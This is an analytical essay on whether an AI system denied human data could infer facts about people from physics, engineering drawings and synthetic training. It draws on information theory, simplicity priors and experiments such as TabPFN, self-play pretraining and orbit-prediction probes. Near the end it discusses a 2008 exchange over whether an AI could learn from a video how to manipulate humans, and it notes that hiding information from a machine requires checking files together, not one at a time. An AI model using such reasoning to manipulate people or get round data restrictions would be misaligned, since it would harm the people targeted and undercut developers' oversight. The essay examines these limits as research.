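Ebtekar and colleagues take up Schurz's idea that only accessible methods count as rivals, so a forecaster can't be faulted for doing worse than someone who has next year's newspaper. They measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it, which depends on what the reader already has. One can point to *Hamlet* by writing out the play, sending a compressed file, giving a download command or, if the reader knows the play by heart, writing "Text of Hamlet".

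They use "information vantage point" to mean everything a reasoner can access. For an AI program on a computer, this includes its own code, the installed software and whatever it can download, but not a stranger's private files or next year's share prices. Their ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, except that the programs it considers can look up anything in the vantage point. An elaborate method therefore counts as simple if a short command can fetch it. This also deals with the choice of language, because the languages a reasoner knows are part of its vantage point.

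Their main theorem compares the ideal reasoner with any rival. In slightly simplified notation,

L(*M*, *x*) − L(*R*, *x*) ≤ I(*R* : *x* | *q*) + *c*.

Here *x* is the data to be predicted, *q* is the information in the vantage point, *M* is the ideal reasoner and *R* is the rival. L is the number of bits needed to record the data using a predictor's forecasts, as in the comparison of coin forecasters. I(*R* : *x* | *q*) is the number of bits by which the rival's program shortens the description of the data for someone who already has *q*. The constant *c* does not depend on the data, the rival or the vantage point. A rival can beat the ideal reasoner only to the extent that its program already contained information about the data.

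The ideal reasoner needs about 1,000 bits to describe 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. A rival with the results written into its program needs none, and having that program would save anyone else 1,000 bits in describing the tosses. A program that contains 1,000 tosses of another coin is just as long, but those tosses give it no advantage.

The proof is short. If the ideal reasoner could read the rival's program, it would do at least as well as the rival, up to a constant, because it could run that program. The rival's lead over the ideal reasoner without the program is therefore at most the value of reading it, which I(*R* : *x* | *q*) measures. A further theorem shows that nobody can produce such a rival at will. For example, a 20-bit program that uses the vantage point and random numbers will produce rivals that contain, on average, at most about 20 bits of information about the data, up to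 a constant.

Sterkenburg objects to using Solomonoff induction as a universal method. No computer can run it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable predictor can match every computable rival. An approximation of Solomonoff induction has to stop calculating at some point, and if a computable rule determines when it stops, the approximation is a computable predictor, so Putnam's proof applies to it.

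Ebtekar and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem holds only for probabilistic predictions scored in bits. If a predictor has to choose 0 or 1, there is a sequence on which the ideal reasoner is wrong every time, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. They think such a sequence is unlikely to arise naturally.

Their argument still seems the strongest of the four, because it needs no assumption about how orderly the world is. However, it guarantees only how well the ideal reasoner does compared with other methods. They concede that nobody can be sure the world has any structure, and the ideal reasoner predicts coin tosses no better than anyone else. If a machine has access only to physics and a few drawings, the theorem implies that no method within the machine's reach would use them much better than the ideal reasoner. Whether the ideal reasoner would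 be 51% or 99% accurate on a question about people depends on how much information about people the physics and the drawings contain.

### Why single out humans?

None of these arguments guarantees that the world will stay orderly, and this limitation applies to every subject, not only to humans. The counting proof works for any yes/no question, such as whether the next electron will have the same charge as the last, whether a bridge will hold, or whether most people fear snakes. People already reject the uniform prior when they act on such predictions, for example by walking across a bridge because they expect it to hold.

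Someone who trusts physics but uses the no-free-lunch objection against inferences about people must therefore hold a mixed prior that favors order in physics but gives every possible answer about people equal probability. This prior is mathematically consistent, but the theorems don't support it, since they apply equally to all subjects, and everyday experience counts against it. We can estimate roughly how tall people are from the doorways they use, which would be a strange coincidence if facts about people had no connection with the things they build.

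Inferences about people may still be harder than inferences in physics, because of one-sided data, accidents of history and missing feedback. But these obstacles depend on the particular data and question, and they vary in severity, so they cannot show that no reasoner could infer any facts about humans.

Suppose a reasoner gives a probability of 10% to the hypothesis that designers who draw in a certain style always have a certain habit, and 90% to the hypothesis that the habit is a coin toss for each designer. The probability that a designer with that style has the habit is then 55%. If the reasoner checks ten such designers and finds the habit every time, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to about 99%. This is consistent with the theorem about learning to learn, because the initial 10% already made some series of results more probable than others.

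Physicists have been able to check their predictions for centuries, so they needed only a little initial trust that the world is orderly. A reasoner that cannot check its predictions stays at 55% unless it has other evidence about the link, and its answer is only as good as its prior.

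## Can a machine have a prior that fits the world without human data?

A reasoner that gets no feedback on its guesses about people is only as good as its prior, and the structured-world reply assumes that the prior already fits the world. Part of a machine's prior comes from its design, which can favour some generalisations over others before any training. Developers can add to this prior by training the machine on artificial data generated by a program or on real data about the world. A machine kept away from human material would have to rely on its design, artificial data and observations of nature.

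### A preference built into the design

A neural network computes its answers using adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes until the answers are right. Large networks have more weights than training examples, so they could fit the examples in countless ways, nearly all of which would fail on new cases. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether the design itself steers networks away from these bad fits in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*.

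Their main experiment used networks that take seven yes/no inputs and give a yes/no answer. The inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The researchers gave a network random weights 100 million times and noted which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how much its list of answers compresses. A function's frequency fell exponentially with its complexity, as in the formula that Johnston and colleagues used for genomes.

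How steeply the probability drops matters because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra unit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each unit, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is equally probable. If it falls only by a factor of 1.9, each level is about 170 times as probable as the level 100 units below it, so nearly all the probability lies with complex functions. In networks with a narrow range of initial weights, the two effects nearly cancelled.

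With one kind of artificial neuron, drawing the initial weights from a wider range weakens the preference for simplicity. The researchers trained a narrow-range and a wide-range network on 64 of the 128 combinations until they got all 64 right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training answers, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance on the rest. When the correct function was simple, the narrow-range network did clearly better than the wide-range one. Even the wide-range network made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this preference was still too weak to make up for the number of complex functions.

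Because the two networks differed only in their initial weights, the result is good evidence that the preference for simplicity causes the better performance. A wider range of initial weights also led to more mistakes on handwritten digits and small photographs.

When the correct function was very complex, both networks did poorly. A preference for simple solutions can also mislead on hard problems. A program that has to tell cows from camels might do well in training by checking for grass, then fail on a cow at the beach. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* therefore recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have long gone unsolved.

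A preference for simplicity also doesn't contain any particular facts. The prior of a network with random weights gives gravity no more probability than any other rule that is equally simple for that network. Designers have also built in fewer assumptions over time, so more of the prior now has to come from training. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that image networks with only a few built-in assumptions overtook methods that relied on hand-made features, and that designs with even weaker assumptions have since largely replaced those networks.

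### Training on invented data

TabPFN, a neural network that Hollmann and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, predicts missing values in tables, such as a list of houses that gives the size and age of every house but the price of only some. Its developers trained it only on artificial tables and tested it on real ones. The program that generates the artificial tables acts as a prior, since it makes some kinds of table common and others rare. By learning to fill in these tables, the network learns to make the predictions that the prior implies.

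Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, considers the results of this approach remarkably strong, but notes that they depend on a carefully crafted prior. Many researchers argue that such a prior has to resemble the data people will use the network on. If so, the generator passes on some of what its designers know about real tables, many of which are about people.

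Bloem wanted to generate training data with as few assumptions as possible. Purely random characters contain no patterns to learn, but the output of a random computation does. Bloem gave a small network random weights, fed it random characters and collected the characters it produced. Each batch came from a new random network, and some of the output became input for later networks, which added further patterns. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then learned to predict the next character in about 20 million of these sequences, each 512 characters long.

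Bloem tested the transformer, without further training, on Wikipedia, computer code and a 1901 German book about the position of women. A forecast that gives all 256 possible characters an equal chance uses eight bits per character, and the transformer used fewer on every test. On the real data, it also did substantially better than a simple model that counts which characters have followed the last few characters in the same excerpt. Larger transformers did better than smaller ones.

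The transformer did not beat this rival on most of the artificial tests. In one, six random bits were followed by the same six in reverse order, over and over. A person would soon notice the pattern, but the transformer did not master it. When Bloem trained a transformer further on Wikipedia or Linux code, it reached about the same level as one that started from random weights, but about a million examples sooner.

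The real test data came from people, but the transformer's training contained no facts about them. It could use up to 511 earlier characters of each excerpt and had learned to look for patterns in them, such as which characters are common.

Bloem answers the no-free-lunch theorem by assuming that a computer with a source of randomness could simulate the process that produces the data. Suppose that one in a million randomly generated programs behaves like the true source of some data. The mixture of all the programs then gives the data at least a millionth of the probability that the true source gives them. An ideal code based on the mixture therefore needs at most about 20 more bits to record the data than one based on the true source. For a megabyte of data, 20 bits are negligible. But a program with the spelling of English built in would be far rarer than one in a million, and the extra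 bits could exceed the size of a small dataset.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained the generator too. One network, the generator, writes short programs in a language that can express any computation, and a second network, the learner, practises predicting their output. The generator is rewarded for programs whose output would change the learner's weights in a similar direction to its recent training. The researchers had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but random output is as hard to predict as any and contains nothing to learn.

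By round 512, the generator had written programs that produce Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. None of these turned up among 164 million programs that the researchers drew at random.

The next table shows how many bits a small version of the learner needed per byte, or character, of data it had never trained on. The last column is for the same kind of learner trained on random programs.

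| Test data | Self-play | Random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| Source code in the language C | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Classical melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Small photographs | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| Audio recordings | 2.27 | 3.93 |
| Human DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Self-play helped on everything except random bytes, where no training can help. The result for text is still poor, since 5.34 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 40 equally likely characters. Larger learners did better, and scores improved steadily with computing power. Cowsik and colleagues also compared self-play with training on strings from random artificial grammars, in which phrases nest inside one another. Training on the grammars worked better for text and code, while self-play worked better for images, music and audio.

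The learner could also work out a rule from a few examples. Given a series of sums, it first guessed common characters, then copied characters it had just seen, and by about the eighth example began to add correctly. Learners trained on random programs or artificial grammars failed most of these tests. The learner's success is the best evidence in the experiment for the structured-world reply, because its prior came from artificial data and let it work out the rule from a few examples.

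Nearly all the test data came from people, but the tests only asked for the next character or the result of a simple rule, never for a fact about a person. Cowsik and colleagues hold that contingent facts can only come from contact with the world in question. They express this in a formula for the learner's average cost in bits,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ,

where N is the size of the network, D_c is the amount of contingent information it has received, D_u is the amount of general structure, and the remaining letters are constants. Self-play increases D_u, so the last term shrinks, and a larger network shrinks the term with N. The term with D_c stays where it is, however long the training lasts. The formula is an interpretation that the researchers did not test directly, but its main point is hard to dispute. No amount of practice on invented programs would reveal which word Hungarians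 use for bread.

### Predicting orbits without the law

Observations of nature, unlike invented programs, are at least about the right world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used simulated orbits to test what a network learns from such data. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million artificial solar systems that followed Newton's laws. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions.

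Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits well in the early 17th century, by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with laws of force and motion that apply to many other things. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned something like Newton's laws or only something like Kepler's ellipses.

The researchers' inductive bias probe tests which functions a learner favours by seeing how it extends a few examples. They trained copies of the transformer further on 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. The right answers depended only on masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities that matter in Newton's mechanics. A learner with a Newtonian prior would give similar answers for two orbits whenever these quantities were similar. The transformer often gave similar answers when these quantities were very different, and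 different answers when they were nearly the same.

The researchers then trained the transformer to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law is

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. A program searched for the formula that best described the transformer's predictions, and did so separately for five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them resembling Newton's. According to one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on the distance at all. When the researchers gave a simpler learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

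A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so its positions alone would not be enough to work out the force on it. The researchers largely avoided this problem by including two force measurements from every test system in the training data. A system's masses stay the same, so if the force is 8 units at one distance, Newton's law predicts 2 units at twice that distance, whatever the masses are. The researchers also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again got a formula that made no physical sense.

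Networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello chose legal ones about 90% of the time. When researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the position wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. This suggests that the network had learned roughly as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move, which was all its original training had rewarded.

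Vafa and colleagues show that a network can predict very accurately on one task with a prior that doesn't help on a closely related task. They tested particular networks, and a better reasoner might get Newton's law from the same simulated orbits, as Newton did from real ones. The law is short, so a strong simplicity prior would favour it. Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbital data with a neural network in 2023, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into its design, so part of the answer came from the designers.

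### From physics to people

If a prior can fail to carry over between the positions of planets and the forces on them, a prior fitted to physics could easily fail on people, because physics and psychology are much less closely related. The experiments with invented data are more encouraging, because they show that some habits of prediction, such as expecting repetition, carry over from random programs to text, melodies and photographs. These habits are useful once a machine has some human data to apply them to, but they include no expectations about people in particular, such as that people feel embarrassed or keep promises to their friends.

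Some expectations that work well in physics would mislead a machine about people. Physical laws are the same everywhere, so a physicist who has measured how a stone falls in London can rely on the result in Beijing. Someone who had only seen mourners wear black in London and made the same assumption about funerals would be confidently wrong about places where the traditional colour is white. A prior for human customs has to let them vary from place to place while still making it likely that neighbours dress alike.

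It is also hard to completely keep human knowledge out of a machine's prior, because people choose the design and the generator. Cowsik and colleagues used web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, though never to train the networks. They added ten instructions to the programming language because such steps are common in programs people write, and they picked the reward after trying several at small scale. Bloem adjusted the settings partly on samples of Wikipedia and the German book. The transformer came out of research on translating human languages. In the terms of Ebtekar and colleagues, these choices add some of the designers' knowledge to the machine's information vantage point.

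Some of these channels convey little information. Picking the best of 1,000 combinations of settings can convey at most about ten bits about the text used for the comparison, far too little to describe how people think. A generator can convey much more, because its designers can write into it whatever they know about the data they expect. For example, a table generator that made income rise with education would give a network a fact about people before it had seen a real table.

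## Which facts about humans could be inferred, and which could not?

A machine has to infer from evidence any facts about people that its designers do not build into its prior. Once the no-free-lunch theorems are set aside, the limit on inferring a fact is the mutual information between the fact and the evidence, calculated from their actual joint distribution in the world. In the extreme case, Toussaint's condition, values at different points share no information and the limit is zero. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives the limits for less extreme cases.

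### What thinking cannot add

Suppose the friend who misreports a coin toss 11 times in 100, and so passes on about half a bit, tells a second friend, who misreports what she hears just as often. The second friend's report is wrong about 20 times in 100 and carries only about 0.29 bits about the toss. Nobody who hears that report can recover the lost information, however clever they are, unless they have some other way to learn about the toss.

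This is an instance of the data-processing inequality. For a fact *X*, evidence *Y*, and anything *Z* that someone computes from *Y* alone,

I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*).

The proof counts the information that *Y* and *Z* together carry about *X* in two ways:

I(*X*; *Y*) + I(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) = I(*X*; *Z*) + I(*X*; *Y* | *Z*).

The bar means "for someone who already knows". Since *Z* came from *Y* alone, it adds nothing for someone who already knows *Y*, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. More computing power therefore never increases the information in a drawing.

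But background knowledge can increase how much a reasoner learns from the same drawing. Someone who knows that drivers usually sit nearer the middle of the road can tell from a right-hand steering wheel that the car's owners drive on the left. Someone without that knowledge can't tell from the wheel which side they drive on, and someone who believes that drivers sit next to the kerb gets the wrong answer and would have done better without the drawing. The inequality still holds in each case if we count the background knowledge as something the reasoner already had.

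Robert Fano, a colleague of Shannon's, turned missing information into a limit on correct guesses. If there are *N* equally likely options and the evidence carries *I* bits about which one is true, the chance of naming the right one is at most

(*I* + 1) / log₂ *N*.

If there are about a million equally likely options, identifying one takes about 20 bits. A reasoner whose evidence carries 4 bits can guess the right option at most 5/20, or 25%, of the time. To see why, suppose the reasoner makes its best guess and an informant then supplies the missing information. The informant needs at most one bit to say whether the guess was right and, if it was wrong, at most 20 more to name the true option. On average these messages have to supply the missing 16 bits, so the guess must be wrong at least 15/20 of the time.

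| Number of equally likely options | 1 bit of evidence | 4 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a thousand | 20% | 50% | no limit |
| About a million | 10% | 25% | 55% |
| About a billion | 7% | 17% | 37% |

These are upper limits, and the actual chance can be far lower. If the evidence always eliminates 15 of every 16 options, it carries 4 bits and leaves about 65,000 candidates, so the best guess is almost always wrong. If the evidence instead reveals the full answer one time in five and nothing otherwise, it also carries 4 bits on average, but the reasoner is right 20% of the time.

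The possible answers to a question are often not equally likely, which helps a reasoner whose prior matches their actual frequencies. There are about 7,000 languages, but a guess that a randomly chosen person grew up speaking Mandarin will be right more than 10% of the time, even with no evidence about that person.

### Weak links

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argues that a bit with exactly zero correlation to a quantity is useless for inferring it, but that even the tiniest correlation gives some information. He means correlation across all computable universes, weighted by their simplicity.

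Statistical correlation is not quite the right measure here, because it can be zero even when one quantity determines another. Suppose a number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chances. Its correlation with its square is zero, yet anyone who knows the number knows the square. Mutual information is positive in this case, and it is zero only if the two quantities are independent.

Several pieces of evidence can together reveal a fact even when each piece has zero mutual information with it. If someone tosses two fair coins and writes down only whether they match, we can't infer anything about the first coin from the note alone or from the second coin alone, but we can work it out from both. So developers who want to keep a machine from learning something can't establish that a collection of files is harmless by checking each file separately.

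Weak clues also add up if they are independent. A clue that answers a yes/no question correctly 55% of the time carries only about 0.007 bits, but the majority of 1,001 such clues is right about 99.9% of the time. If all 1,001 come from the habits of one draughtsman, they may provide little more information than a single clue. Some clues are also too weak to matter in practice. If each clue is right 50.001% of the time, a reasoner needs about ten billion independent ones to be 98% sure.

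### Three frames of a falling apple

Laws of nature are the easiest facts to infer from sparse, remote evidence, because they hold everywhere and take few numbers to state. They also constrain human bodies, since gravity limits how a large land animal can be built.

Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newtonian mechanics higher. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends. The computational physicist titotal reads this as a claim about what the superintelligence would deduce. On that reading, Newton's law of gravity should be near the top of its list of hypotheses after three frames, and general relativity should be reasonably probable after one frame each of apple and grass.

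titotal grants that images can teach a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near its centre move further than those near its edge. Some marks vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame shows that the speed changes. After that, the returns diminish fast, because the 21st frame mostly repeats what the first 20 showed. The raw size of a file is also no guide to its information. With the lens cap on, an expensive camera records no more than a cheap one.

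A falling apple shows almost no sign of the attraction between masses that Newton's law describes. Two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds of undisturbed drifting, each would move about a billionth of a metre. A gentle breeze, by titotal's estimate, pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. To measure the attraction in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Video of two apples falling side by side without approaching each other would, if anything, be evidence against Newton's law.

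Many explanations simpler than Newton's fit the frames. The ground may push or pull on everything equally, or the camera may be inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, which a simplicity prior penalizes. The frames also don't show how the force depends on distance, because Earth's pull strengthens by only about three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre.

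General relativity is harder still to single out. Astronomers confirmed it using a discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit and the 1.75-arcsecond bending of starlight passing the Sun. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion. titotal adds that the essay's two pictures, an apple and a field of grass, were computer graphics made without either theory. A reasoner that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

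Some of titotal's readers defended Yudkowsky. One estimated that general relativity takes less than a kilobyte of computer code, while a few images can contain megabytes. Another replied that the reasoner would also have to infer a camera, a planet and the existence of apples, which take much more information to describe than the laws. Others suggested that it should study the light instead of the fall, since shadows and reflections might lead to the equations of electromagnetism and from there to relativity.

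The kilobyte estimate doesn't settle whether general relativity could be inferred, because a theory's probability also depends on its rivals. Suppose Newton's theory takes 1,000 bits to describe and Einstein's takes 2,000. A simplicity prior then makes Einstein's theory less probable by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and evidence can reduce that gap only where the two theories predict different pixels, which they never do in these frames. General relativity remains a candidate, but a reasoner that considers every program would have included it before seeing the first frame.

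Yudkowsky's sentence is therefore defensible if "consider" means only that, and titotal is right that the frames would not give the reasoner a theory it could rely on. The route through light is less clear, and nobody in the exchange worked it out in detail. titotal also allows that no real AI would be confined to a few frames. An AI with a physics textbook would have the results of all the relevant experiments.

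### Rediscovering relativity from old books

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a test with far more data than three frames. Developers would train a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article for China's Science and Technology Daily, describes some of the first attempts at such tests. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model only on data from before 1900, then described to it experiments that physicists of the time could have done. He also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly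 failed, imitating the phrasing of old physics texts without following the physics.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. The paper suggests that such models could test Hassabis's question, but its first measurements concern history. Levine and colleagues measured how many bits the model needed to encode each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events. The model needed more bits for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s.

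Levine and his colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction", but they are difficult to build. According to 张, the 1930 model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, because some historical sources are misdated and digitisation introduces errors. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A right answer about an event after the cutoff is a sign of leakage, but wrong answers don't rule it out, since a model may be unable to recall an event it saw in training.

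Another experiment shows how easily memory can be mistaken for insight. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a modern language model pairs of rival theories and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. One pair was Einstein's account of moving bodies and Lorentz's, which relied on an invisible medium called the aether. Another pair explained a strange diffraction pattern either by a new kind of ordered solid, the quasicrystal, or by ordinary crystals grown together. With the real names in place, the model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers renamed every identifier, its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance.

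Relativity was the exception. The model got it right every time even with the names hidden, because the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) identifies the theory whatever the symbols are called. There were only 12 trials per episode and condition, but the drop on quasicrystals from 100% to 50% is hard to explain unless the model recognized the episode when it could see the names. A designer who renames things to hide a fact from a machine may fail, because the form of an equation can identify its origin.

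None of these results shows that old physics texts lack the information needed for relativity. Einstein had little more information to work from, and the tested models are small by 2026 standards. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Keyon Vafa makes a similar reservation about the orbit experiments, which tested only whether AI had so far moved from good predictions to a model of the world. Stronger systems with access to modern literature have found new ideas. In May 2026, 张 reports, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Vafa's co-author Sendhil Mullainathan calls the disproof a genuine conceptual advance, though it combined ideas already in the literature.

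*The Einstein Test* proposes what may be a stricter test. Developers would submit a system's design and training procedure before an expert committee chose the breakthrough it must rediscover. The system would then learn from a dataset that excludes all later knowledge. Even a pass would only show what a system can infer from people's accumulated writing, which is a much richer source than a few images.

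### Information that is there but out of reach

A reasoner may also fail to extract information that its evidence contains. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* distinguishes between everything that follows from a set of data and what a reasoner can work out in practice. Its example is the travelling-salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The map determines the answer, and trying every route would find it, but there are more than 10³⁷² routes through 200 cities.

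The essay overstates this example. Better methods can rule out nearly all routes without trying them. In 2006, mathematicians published the provably shortest route through 85,900 points in a chip-manufacturing problem. A problem that is intractable in the worst case may be manageable in the cases people meet. The pseudonymous computer scientist who wrote the essay also acknowledges that such hard problems do not prove a limit on learning.

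Cryptography is a better example, since cryptographers look for problems that stay hard. In public-key encryption, each user publishes one key and keeps another secret. The public key determines the private one, so in Shannon's sense it contains all the information in the private key. The system is secure only because computing the private key from the public one would take too long.

The essay's main argument is that discovering gravity must take some minimum number of steps, however capable the reasoner is, unless the results of some steps are built in. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish what the minimum is. The computer scientist guesses that it is large, but doesn't compare it with the number of steps a large data centre could perform.

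Facts about people would be harder to infer than facts about gravity. A machine could try to infer psychology from physics by simulating the evolution of life, as Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner would. Evolution on Earth took about four billion years and involved the whole surface of the planet, so a real machine would need shortcuts and would have to know which details it could safely leave out. Even a perfect simulation would produce many possible species, and the machine would still need evidence about which of them had built it.

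### Ten fingers and round numbers

Human engineering can supply that kind of evidence. Suppose a machine knows that its makers evolved on a planet and use tools. It gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that they have ten fingers. It then receives drawings in which parts are 50, 100 and 200 units long, so the makers seem to round to tens. Say that ten-fingered makers would do this with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.05. The updated probability is

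(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 64%.

The round numbers are 16 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, so the odds in favor of the first rise from 1:9 to 16:9.

The result depends on likelihoods that the machine has to get from somewhere. People with ten fingers don't always count or measure in tens. The Babylonians wrote numbers in base 60, and American carpenters divide inches into sixteenths. If ten-fingered makers used decimal sizes only 40% of the time, the probability of ten fingers would be 47%. If instead other makers used them 20% of the time, perhaps because ten suited them for another reason, it would be 31%. A second drawing from the same factory would add almost nothing, because both drawings follow the same convention. A machine that treated the two as independent would be far too confident, at 97%.

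A machine could not have derived from physics that humans have ten fingers. Some of the earliest four-limbed animals had six, seven or eight digits on a limb, and five became standard among their descendants. If another number had become standard, people might now count in twelves or sixteens. A machine can infer this accident of evolution from the drawings because it influenced how people count.

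### What evolution repeats

Biologists disagree about how much of evolution is accident. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1989 that replaying the history of life from an early point would produce a very different outcome. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, emphasises convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, independently evolved eyes with a lens and a retina. The more convergence there is, the more a machine could work out about evolved creatures from their environment alone.

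A long-running experiment with the gut bacterium *E. coli* has tested this on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations from nearly identical cells and fed them all the same small amount of glucose. The liquid also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. All 12 populations evolved faster growth on glucose and larger cells. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to eat the citrate, which none of the other 11 had yet done.

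Lenski's team had frozen samples along the way, so they could restart evolution from different points. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported the replays in 2008. They found no citrate-eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, nor among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often. The team concluded that by about generation 20,000 the population had acquired some mutation that did not itself let the bacteria eat citrate but made the later step possible.

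A forecaster who knew only the strain and the food could thus have predicted that the bacteria in every flask would grow faster, but not that those in one flask would evolve to eat citrate. The ability was rare partly because of the conditions, though, and strong selection made it nearly routine in a later experiment. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food and obtained 46 independent citrate-eaters, with the first decisive mutations appearing after as few as 12 generations.

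Both results concern one ability in one species of bacterium, so they provide little direct evidence about minds. They do suggest that a machine could plausibly infer traits that evolution strongly favours in an environment, such as avoiding injury, from the environment itself. They also suggest that to infer traits that need a rare preparatory step, or that several kinds of creature could do equally well without, the machine would need some record of what happened.

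### A video of a falling rock

Readers of Yudkowsky's story argued about this in its comments in 2008. One doubted that an AI could deduce our psychology from a video of a falling rock. His objection was that such a video was as likely to come from any number of alien species as from humans, not that it held too few bits. Marcello, another reader, replied that he was not being creative enough, and that the AI would learn a lot about our psychology from what the video revealed. Another objection was that Marcello was assuming the AI already knew about planets, gravity, minerals, optics and human eyes.

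The sceptic accepted that such clues would narrow the possibilities somewhat. He thought they would still leave open how to manipulate us, since many different psychologies could arise even among oxygen-breathing creatures with three-colour vision on a planet the size of ours. He allowed that evolution might be strongly convergent in some relevant way, which would be an exception. If the AI also had to consider universes with other laws, he doubted that it could even deduce chemistry.

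His claim that the video was equally likely to come from any species is too strong, because engineers designed the camera and the file format for human eyes. Most cameras record red, green and blue because people have three kinds of colour-sensitive cell. The frame rate is high enough for people to see continuous motion, and common formats store colour in less detail than brightness because people hardly notice the loss. A machine that knew optics could work out a good deal about human vision from these choices.

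The sceptic's conclusion about manipulation still seems right. By the data-processing inequality, the video can't carry more information about what frightens or persuades people than the camera designers' choices did, and those choices depended mainly on eyesight. An easily persuaded species and a stubborn one would build cameras that worked alike if their eyes worked alike.

Other technical data carry more information about behaviour. The rungs of a ladder are about 30 centimetres apart, which fits human legs. Ordinary screws tighten clockwise, the direction in which a right-handed person can twist harder. Many lawnmowers have a bar that the user has to hold down to keep the blade turning. A machine that worked out what the bar was for could infer that users sometimes lose concentration or trip, and that somebody wanted to prevent injuries. It couldn't tell from the drawing whether the manufacturer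 cared about the users, feared lawsuits or was obeying a regulation. Inferring people's wants from their behaviour is a further problem, even with plenty of data.

### Words and other accidents

A machine can infer a historical accident only from evidence that carries some trace of it. Suppose a language has 15 consonants and 5 vowels. It then has 5,625 possible words of the form consonant, vowel, consonant, vowel, so specifying which one means "bread" takes about 12.5 bits. A machine could learn almost nothing about the choice from baking, nutrition or the shape of an oven. By Fano's inequality, even one bit of evidence would give it at most a 16% chance of naming the word, and in practice the chance would usually be far lower.

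General principles narrow the possible words for things a little. Words that people use often tend to be short, and a machine could predict this because short names for common things save effort. In many unrelated languages the word for "mother" resembles *mama*, probably because babies find those sounds easy. A machine that knew how an infant's mouth develops might guess that word, but this knowledge would not help it guess the word for "bread".

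A single label can reveal a fact that no amount of reasoning could. If an engineer's drawing of a Hungarian bakery has *kenyér* written on the tray for loaves, a machine that can recognise the tray's purpose has a good candidate for the Hungarian word for bread. Removing labels from drawings therefore hides some facts almost completely, but a machine could still infer the length of people's legs from the drawings.

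One historical accident can also give information about another. Most countries that drive on the left were once under British rule, and many of them use English as an official language. A right-hand steering wheel therefore raises the probability that the car's owner uses the English word "bread". No law of physics or engineering connects the two, so a machine could use the link only if it knew some history or had seen enough countries to notice the pattern.

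## Is a preference for simple explanations enough to infer what people want?

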